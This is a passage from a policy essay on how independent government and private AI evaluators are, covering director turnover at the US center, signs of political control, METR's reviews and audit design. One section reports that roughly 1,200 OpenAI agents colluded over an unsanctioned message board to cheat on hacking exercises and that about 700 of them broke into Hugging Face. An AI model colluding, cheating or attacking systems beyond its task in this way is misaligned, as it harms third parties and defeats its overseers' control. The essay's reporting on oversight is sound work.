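The U.S. Department of Commerce chose Elizabeth Kelly, then an economic adviser in the Biden White House, as the center's first director, according to a CAISI notice dated 7 February 2024. She left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Burns lasted less than a week in April 2026 (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026), and Fall resigned that July (Stanciuc).

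There are 1,032 days, or 2.83 years, between Kelly's appointment and 5 December 2026. The turnover rate is the number of departures, excluding acting heads, divided by that time. The rate depends on whether Burns ever formally started.

| Departures counted | Rate per year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Fall | 0.71 | 16% |
| Kelly, Burns and Fall | 1.06 | 3.5% |

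Cukierman and colleagues thought that a central bank's independence declines seriously when its governor changes more often than somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 times a year, or once every four to five years. They chose that range because most countries hold elections at least that far apart, so a governor with a shorter tenure can't easily plan beyond one government. The US center's rate is about three to five times as high. With Burns included, it is above Argentina's average of 0.93, the highest in their sample.

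Two or three departures are still too few to prove much. At a true rate of 0.25, we would expect about 0.7 departures in this period. If departures happen at random and independently (a Poisson process), the chance of two or more is:

1 − e^(−0.706) × (1 + 0.706) ≈ 0.16

An agency right at the threshold would therefore have at least two departures about one time in six. If we leave Burns out, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.09 to 2.6 departures a year, which ranges from the rate of a stable central bank to one much higher than that of Argentina's central bank.

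The departures weren't independent of each other either, since Burns's removal created the vacancy that Fall filled. Kelly left 16 days after President Trump's inauguration. Cukierman and colleagues would consider a departure so soon after a change of government a bad sign, but Kelly had come from the previous president's staff and might have left anyway. 24matins notes that nobody gave a reason for Fall's exit. People are also more likely to calculate this rate for an agency that has just lost its head, which makes a high result less surprising.

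A young body can cross the turnover threshold by losing a single director. The UK institute has lost one permanent director in about three years, or roughly 0.3 a year, and he went on to lead the government's AI Taskforce. A threshold designed for central bank governors may be too strict for a field where people change jobs quickly.

Vacancies may be more informative than departures. Nobody seems to have held the US job permanently between Kelly and Burns, so the center has had a permanent director for only about 15 of its first 34 months. A turnover rate doesn't reflect this gap because it counts only departures, and nobody can leave an empty post.

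### Signs to track

Turnover is one of six signs that an outsider could follow from public records. All of them have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What to record | Innocent explanation for a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of heads | Start and end dates, reasons given, who took over | Better-paid jobs elsewhere |
| Share of completed tests published | Tests known to have finished, and reports released | Unfixed flaws or trade secrets |
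| Delay | Days from the end of a test to its report | Too few staff |
| Share of unwelcome findings | Reports that embarrass the minister or a favoured company | Safer models |
| Gap between report and press release | Claims in the press release that the report doesn't support | Careless summarising |
| Changes of mandate | Dated copies of the body's official tasks | New risks that deserve attention |

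Outsiders often can't tell what share of its tests a body publishes, because they don't know how many it has completed. The US center said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40. By then it had published reports on two DeepSeek releases and one Kimi model, and joint reports with Britain on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If those were its only reports, it had published at most one in eight of its tests, and no one had yet reported an order to stop publishing. A low share is therefore weak evidence of political pressure, though a sudden fall is stronger evidence.

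Outsiders have had even less information since May, because the White House has also kept its testing framework secret. An evaluation body that wanted outside scrutiny could publish the number of tests it completes each quarter without naming the models.

A body's average publication delay can look short because it leaves out reports that were never published. If a body finishes ten tests, publishes five after 30 days and still hasn't published the others after 200, its average delay for published reports is 30 days. Outsiders should also list the unpublished tests and how many days each has waited.

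Anyone measuring the share of unwelcome findings should decide what counts as unwelcome before reading the results. They could note whether the minister has praised the company or promised a policy that depends on the answer. Small samples are also a problem. If a fifth of honest findings would be unwelcome, a body that hides nothing still has an 11% chance (0.8^10) of publishing ten reports in a row without one. That chance falls below 5% at 14 reports.

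Comparing an evaluation report with its press release is the easiest check for an outsider, because it needs only two public documents. For each claim in the press release, a reader can look for the number, the test conditions and the uncertainty behind it. If the report describes a model that broke into a network in one of ten attempts with its filters off, a press release that calls the model safe has left out all three. The comparison reveals little if officials have already softened the report itself.

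Changes of mandate are usually public, but the old wording can disappear, as the US center's web section on testing agreements did. Anyone can save a dated copy each month, along with a record of who the officials report to. The White House's plan to take over three of the center's officials, which Reuters relayed in October, changed who could give them instructions but not the center's official tasks.

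A government that knows outsiders are watching these signs can also improve them without giving up control. Cukierman and colleagues warned that low turnover doesn't prove a central bank is independent, because an obedient governor may stay in office for a long time. A minister could raise the share of reports published and shorten the average delay by publishing many harmless reports on time.

Several signs that worsen together soon after a political decision are harder to explain away than any one sign alone. Between April and July 2026, the US center lost two directors and reportedly received an order to stop publishing, and an official page about its agreements disappeared. By November, its staff were also answering informally to the White House, according to ABC News. Any one of these could have an ordinary cause, and some probably share a cause, so we can't multiply their probabilities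 as if they were independent. Together they are still much better evidence of political control than the turnover rate.

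## Who can report the findings if the government body cannot?

On 26 June 2026, 17 days after the press reported the halt to the US center's public reports, the American nonprofit METR published a summary of its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Updates* page also lists a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, around the time the White House wanted companies to keep new models from British testers. A private tester kept working while government pressure restricted two official ones. But METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of their models, so it doesn't replace the center's work on chemical weapons or Chinese models.

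### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning.

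*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page analysis, so readers could compare the two (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

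The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data came from one week. Agents had used similar message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that week, but both subjects were out of scope. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them were also out of scope. The investigators couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

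The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a version of that model had played a small part in the attack. In one case, GPT-5.6 failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quote these details from the full report. One of them argues that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

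That criticism is fair as applied to the scope, because a company that chooses the questions can leave out the most damaging ones, just as a minister can. But it goes too far as a criticism of the findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. The investigators also disclosed the limits and took no payment.

### What Anthropic removed

METR got much more time at Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

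Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold details that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but no outside reviewer decided whether it justified each redaction.

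METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Staff at a government evaluation body usually have no such right when a paragraph is cut from their report during clearance, and it would be useful to give them one.

Not all of METR's agreements have been this good. Anthropic could veto publication of the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a veto can influence what people write even if nobody uses it.

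METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's access grew between the two reviews, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as "employee-like". So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost its place because of its criticism, but Anthropic has no legal duty to continue the arrangement.

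In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. In her view, this lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Large redactions weaken that protection even if the evaluator is honest.

### Foreign institutes and universities

The UK institute is the closest substitute for the US center, because it tests the same closed models, sometimes with their filters off. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks while the center was reporting little about American models. US officials can't order British civil servants to withhold a report, but their September request to the companies could have blocked any foreign institute that relied on voluntary access.

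The EU AI Office doesn't need the goodwill of the company or the White House, but it may have to wait until a model is on the market. The Office and the UK institute are therefore more useful together than alone.

When academics buy access to a closed model, the company may suspend an account that it suspects of hacking, which makes it hard to study whether the model will hack. Universities also depend on government grants, but a government would find it hard to pressure every university in the world at once.

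A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give some academics better access to models. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most capable models, including the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 21 days before release. The agency would run a subsidised test-bed where qualified outsiders could examine models before their release. Researchers could publish their findings, within limits needed to protect classified and proprietary information.

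The same bill would create a risk board with some members from outside government, and would have the Commerce Secretary sponsor those members for top-secret clearances. The clearances would address a serious gap, since private testers don't normally know which attacks foreign governments are planning. But the Secretary would choose the outside members and could bar any of them from classified material, and a barred member would lose their seat. The NSA's director would set the terms for using the test-bed. A president who had silenced the US center would have authority over both officials.

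### Auditors required by law

Illinois has passed the first state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House can't cancel a state's audits by giving orders to the Commerce Department, so they are a backup for a federal tester. However, the audits won't produce any findings for more than a year, and Congress could replace the law before then.

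The Great American AI Act draft would override state AI laws and create its own system of private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one and give it enough access to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the US center would certify the auditors and receive their audit reports.

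This makes the auditors a poor backup for the center. If officials had told the center to stop publishing, an alarming audit sent there might never reach anyone else. Requiring auditors to send a public summary to Congress and state regulators when they report to the center would solve this problem. A hostile administration could also threaten an auditor's certification, but letting a court review the loss of certification would reduce that risk.

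Auditors also do different work from testers, mainly comparing what a company does with what it promised to do. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify cleanly, and that the field first needs more evidence. An auditor could find that a company had followed its plan without learning whether the plan works.

### Who picks the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too strict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes placing a federal clearinghouse between companies and auditors. It would accredit and oversee auditing firms and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system.

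Good experimental evidence supports neutral assignment. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories usually hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking would also be harder at an AI company than at a factory, because a second team would need the same access as the first.

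Under accreditation alone, the client still chooses the auditor. Singapore already accredits firms that test AI applications, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* scheme offers them introductions to potential clients. Accreditation may improve the quality of testing, but a tester who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the client.

The Federation argues for overseeing private auditors partly because *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened independent federal agencies. But the president could probably dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse too, and install someone who sent lenient auditors to favoured companies. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make that harder, because anyone could check whether the clearinghouse had followed the draw. The opt-in fees are another weakness, because the company with the most to hide could decline to join.

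### Inspectors general and legislators

The Commerce Department's inspector general can read the US center's emails and drafts, and so is better placed than any outside tester to discover that somebody changed a finding. The inspector general can't test a model, however. If the problem is especially serious, the inspector general can report it to the Secretary, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days.

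No inspector general covers the White House staff, so an investigator could ask the center's employees what Sean Cairncross or Michael Kratsios had told them to do, but would have trouble getting the White House's account. The planned move of three of the center's officials to the White House might also make some of their future records unavailable to investigators. Investigations are also slow. The inspector general's full report on the hurricane statement came out about ten months after the storm, and an AI company might replace a model in that time.

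A congressional committee can subpoena people in the White House and the companies, but it normally needs the majority party's support, and presidents often resist. Representative Khanna was in the minority when he sent his questions about the center in August 2026, so Lutnick did not have to answer them. The House subcommittee that uncovered the interference with the CDC published its main findings on this in 2022, after the administration it was investigating had left office. In Britain, a Commons committee can question the institute's directors, but civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers.

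Legislators can also hear from outside testers. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the OpenAI incident in September 2026. A committee could also demand the evidence that a company had redacted and examine it in a closed session, so that someone outside the company could judge whether the redactions were necessary.

### Which backups fail together?

A backup is most useful when the event that stops the main tester doesn't stop the backup too.

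| Event | US center | UK institute | METR | EU AI Office | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House stops the center's public reports | Can't publish | Can publish | Can publish | Can publish | Can publish |
| White House asks companies to keep models from foreign testers | Keeps access | Loses early access | Keeps access | Can demand access after release | Keeps products on sale |
| A company refuses to cooperate | Loses early access | Loses early access | Loses early access | Can demand access after release | Keeps open-weight models |
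| The test needs secret threat information | Can get it | Can get some | Usually can't | Depends on EU governments | Usually can't |

The US center and the UK institute are fairly independent of each other if one is banned from publishing, but a company can refuse both access to its models. It can also refuse METR, but not the EU AI Office, so METR and the Office are a better pair for closed models. A commissioner who delays the Office's report also can't delay METR's. An inspector general and a congressional committee are likely to fail together when the president's party controls Congress.

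A simple calculation shows why a shared weakness matters. Suppose two testers each fail to report one dangerous finding in five. If their failures are independent, both miss the same finding 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that half of each tester's failures happen because a company has shut out both of them. The chance that both fail rises to about 11%:

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.11

Adding a third tester with the same weakness lowers this only to about 10%, because none of the three can report on a model they haven't seen. Giving one of them a legal right of access to models would lower it more.

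The testers also have financial ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses free computing from them, worth about $400,000 at list prices in the OpenAI investigation alone. It lists the UK institute among its funders and has a small contract with the EU AI Office. British ministers could therefore weaken METR by cutting the institute's budget. They probably couldn't cripple it, because METR has many other donors and received commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is roughly seven times what the US center receives in a year, although METR may spend the money over several years.

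### Does a second tester deter suppression?

A minister has less reason to hide a finding that somebody else is about to publish, because the minister would then face both the bad news and an accusation of concealing it. This only works if the minister expects another tester to study the same risk in the same model. The UK institute's Astra report gave American officials some reason to expect that, which may be partly why the US request to delay British testing mattered.

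Having several testers also lets a government choose the answer it likes. Suppose that five equally honest evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of missing a real danger. If all five publish, the chance that nobody reports the danger is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if a minister can see all five reports and release only one, the chance of finding at least one reassuring report is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

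Depending on who controls publication, the same evaluators can thus make a danger almost impossible to miss or quite easy to hide, even if all of them are honest.

A government could also use private evaluators as an excuse to let its own evaluation body decline. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Officials might reasonably say that this supplements the US center's work, but they could also cite it as a reason not to restore the center's public reports. The companies would then decide how much the public learned. To prevent a government from trying different evaluators until one gives a favorable result, a law could require it to name its evaluators before testing begins and to publish every report they return, with only dangerous details removed.

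## How much independence should such a body have?

A law that fixed an evaluation body's methods, publication dates and leadership for years would also take those decisions away from elected officials. Supporters of political control think the added independence isn't worth that loss, and some of their reasons would hold even if every minister were honest.

### Control by elected politicians

Elena Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that presidential control makes agencies more effective and lets voters know whom to blame. In her view, experts have neither a mandate from voters nor any special skill to make the value judgements behind most agency decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on a similar idea of accountability in his June 2026 ruling on dismissals.

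The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, wants this kind of control over the US center. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to authorise the center to "execute the Administration's AI priorities", give it $50–100 million a year and ban it from diversity work. The institute also wants to protect the center's mission from political turnover. That conflicts with its first request, because any right to direct the testers that this president gains by winning an election would also belong to the next president.

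Kagan's argument is strong for decisions, because voters can reasonably choose a government that accepts more risk in return for faster growth. But whether a model broke into a network in 10 out of 100 attempts is a matter of fact, and a president who changes that number makes it harder for voters to judge his decision. The case for independence is much weaker for the choice of what to test, because that requires a judgment about which dangers matter most.

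### Which risks count?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, thought the testers had strayed from their job. In July 2025 he said NIST should go "back to basics" on standards and measurement science, after which industry could run all the evaluations it liked, FedScoop reported. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the center still focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking. Another government might add discrimination or loss of control over AI. Testers know more than ministers about how likely each danger is, but they have no better claim to decide how much each one matters.

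Value judgements also affect the tests themselves. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that p is the probability that a model is dangerous, M is the cost of missing a real danger and F is the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worth issuing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

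p > F / (F + M)

Testers should warn at any probability of danger above 10% if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but only above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. They cannot determine which ratio to use by testing.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability that a hypothesis is true and let others weigh the consequences of being wrong. An evaluation body should do this whenever it can. But Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows why such a body can't remove values completely. It describes pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and each call on them risked either a false alarm or a missed danger. AI testers make similar calls when they decide whether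 a half-finished attack counts as a success. They can write scoring rules in advance and invite comments on them, but new models will do things that the rules don't cover.

### Experts from one small circle

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Anyone who believes this has reason to worry about testers who used to work at Anthropic. The talent pool is small, and the America First Policy Institute puts the center's staff at 20 to 30 people, many of whom came from frontier AI companies, universities and startups. Some of the people who watch the center have ties to the same circle. Transformer, which has reported on the center's troubles, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds a good deal of AI safety research.

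Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes between experts who answer decision-makers' factual questions, experts who argue for a policy, and "honest brokers" who set out the range of options. Pielke warns against "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. Testers who wanted regulation could do this by running only the tests most likely to alarm people, even if every number they published was correct.

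Political control doesn't remove testers' leanings, and ministers have their own, usually stronger ones. Publishing testers' past employers and financial interests would help more, as would having someone who expects a reassuring result help design each test. Barring testers from evaluating a former employer's models is harder in a small team. If five of 25 testers came from one company, the body would lose a fifth of its testers for those tests, including the people who know the models best.

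### The benefits of being close to power

ABC News doesn't name the people who thought closer ties to Trump could help the center, and the White House official who defended the move to The Information was also anonymous. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists spoke on the record and hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

The anonymous supporters have a better argument than their critics tend to admit. Suppose a body distant from the president gets 90% of its important findings to him unaltered, but he acts on only 20% of those. It then influences 18% of the decisions it should (0.9 × 0.2). A body close to him might get only half of its findings through unaltered, but if he acts on 60% of those, it influences 30%. Economic theory also supports the argument. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that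 an adviser can usually convey more to a decision-maker whose aims are closer to the adviser's own.

But these percentages would differ from one finding to another. A president might act quickly on a warning about a Chinese model but ignore or bury one about a company he has praised. Hospitals, businesses and foreign governments also need the findings, and a private conversation in the White House doesn't help them. An evaluation body can also have influence without being close to the White House. Transformer reports that the companies' safety documents that credit the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities list none from the US center, though the institute's larger staff and budget may explain most of that difference.

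### Secrets without political control

Critics of the halt on public reports accept that some findings must stay secret. Senator Budd, who asked the White House to let the center publish, warned in the same letter that adversaries could steal American technology or tamper with the data that models learn from. But a government can keep such findings secret without giving a minister control over the testers.

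The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps set the secret threshold and decides which models cross it. It proposes that contract research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers already work in secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would probably be better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting pressure.

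### Why a politician might give up control

A minister who can edit findings has trouble convincing anyone that a good result is real. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and honest testers catch 18 of them. They report the other 82 as safe, and two of those, or about 2%, are dangerous. If officials change half of the 18 warnings to say the model is safe, 11 of the 91 models reported as safe are dangerous, or about 12%. Buyers who suspect this will distrust every report that a model is safe, including the accurate ones. A minister who wants foreign customers to trust a domestic model therefore has a selfish reason to give up the power to edit.

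Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic version of this argument about economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They argued that governments can do better by binding themselves, because people anticipate what an unbound government will do. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), add that officials who don't face elections are most useful when voters know little about the right answer, information is hard to get and feedback is slow. AI testing meets all three conditions.

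A reputation for honest testing takes years to build and mostly benefits later ministers, while an alarming report makes headlines immediately. A minister might sincerely support independence in general and still want an exception for a particular report, which is a good reason to write that independence into statute.

### Dividing the work

The usual compromise lets ministers set priorities and make decisions, while evaluators control methods, findings and their release. This division fits the arguments fairly well, because the case for control by elected officials is strongest for decisions and weakest for the record of what a model did. But ministers and evaluators can still intrude on each other's work.

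| Matter | Who decides | How the other side could intrude |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Ministers | Testers propose only the subjects they care about |
| Methods | Evaluators | A minister asks for a test so specific that it dictates the method |
| Findings | Evaluators | A minister defines "dangerous" after seeing the result |
| Release | Evaluators, with a security check | Officials stretch the security check to cover embarrassment |
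| Decisions | Ministers | Testers time a report to force a minister's hand |

Sheila Jasanoff would not expect any such table to settle the matter. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientists who advised American regulators, she found that nobody could draw a clear line between science and policy in advance. Advisers and officials negotiated it as they worked, and their conclusions held up best when both sides accepted where the line fell. An evaluation body therefore needs a way to settle disputes over that line as well as a list of powers. For example, it could publish any instruction its director considers an intrusion, along with the minister's reply.

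### Testing only foreign models

Suppose a minister follows the compromise exactly but orders tests only of foreign models. Suppose also that there are ten leading American models and ten leading Chinese ones, and that three of each have a serious weakness. The testers choose sound methods, examine the ten Chinese models and publish everything. The public learns of three dangerous Chinese models and no dangerous American ones, although nobody has altered a finding.

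The US center's public record resembles this. Since being renamed in June 2025, the center has published at least five assessments of Chinese models, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3, but apparently no comparable report on an American model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than a month after the reported halt. The center also tests American models, so the imbalance comes from what it releases. Giving the testers control over release could fix that, but it wouldn't help if the minister had never allowed the American tests.

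American models do appear in the full GLM-5.2 report, as a yardstick. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores on a set of difficult hacking exercises, with the American models' outer filters switched off:

| Model | Exercises completed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 70.5% |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 65.6% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 48.4% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 39.3% |

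The report correctly presents this as a Chinese model trailing the American leaders, but the same numbers also mean that the American models could do more damage if somebody got past their safeguards. The center tested safeguards separately, on four American models that didn't include Mythos Preview. There is an innocent explanation for the omission, since the center tested versions available to the general public and Mythos wasn't on general sale. Still, readers have no test results for Mythos's safeguards to consider alongside those for its hacking ability.

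The case for testing Chinese models first is reasonable. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that publishing the results would correct an imbalance, because American developers already evaluate their own models rigorously. It adds that popular American coding tools use Chinese models, and that banning those models without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. But American developers' evaluations of their own models are no substitute for government evaluations.

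Politicians can also exploit the comparison. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first DeepSeek report made it clear that "American AI dominates", although the center had stressed that its results were preliminary and that it was not endorsing any model. A simple remedy would be to print the number of models tested from each country beside the number of problems found. In the invented case, the American entry would read "0 problems in 0 models", which would show that no problems were found because no American models were tested.

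### Tests on the body's own initiative

The body could correct the imbalance itself if it had the power to start tests without a minister's request. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending, has a similar power. Its head has complete discretion over what to investigate, but must consider proposals from a committee of MPs and may not question the merits of the government's policy aims. An evaluation body could work under the same limits, reporting what a model does without saying whether ministers should ban it.

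The testers would need spare capacity to use this power, and it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models. If a body can run 40 tests a year and reserves a quarter for tests it chooses, its minister can order only 30.

The larger drawback is weaker accountability. If the testers spent public money on a pet theory, or hurt a company with a mistaken report, the minister could truthfully say that the test wasn't the government's idea. The worries about drawing experts from one small circle are also all stronger when those experts choose what to test. Requiring the director to publish reasons for each test and defend them before a legislative committee would help, though few legislators could judge whether a test addressed a neglected danger or just a pet theory.

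A coverage rule would leave less to discretion. The law could require the same core tests for every model above a published capability score, whichever country it came from. Ministers could add tests but not remove any. If 20 models qualified each year and each took three testers a month, the core tests would need 60 tester-months of work a year, or five full-time testers from a team of 25. The body could then keep a smaller reserve for dangers that the core tests don't cover. The UK institute's test for unsanctioned attacks might once have belonged in that reserve.

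Even then, a director whom the minister can dismiss might never use the reserve. A legislature could ask every year which tests the body had started itself. If there were none for several years, the minister's list might have needed no additions, or the director might have been afraid to make them.
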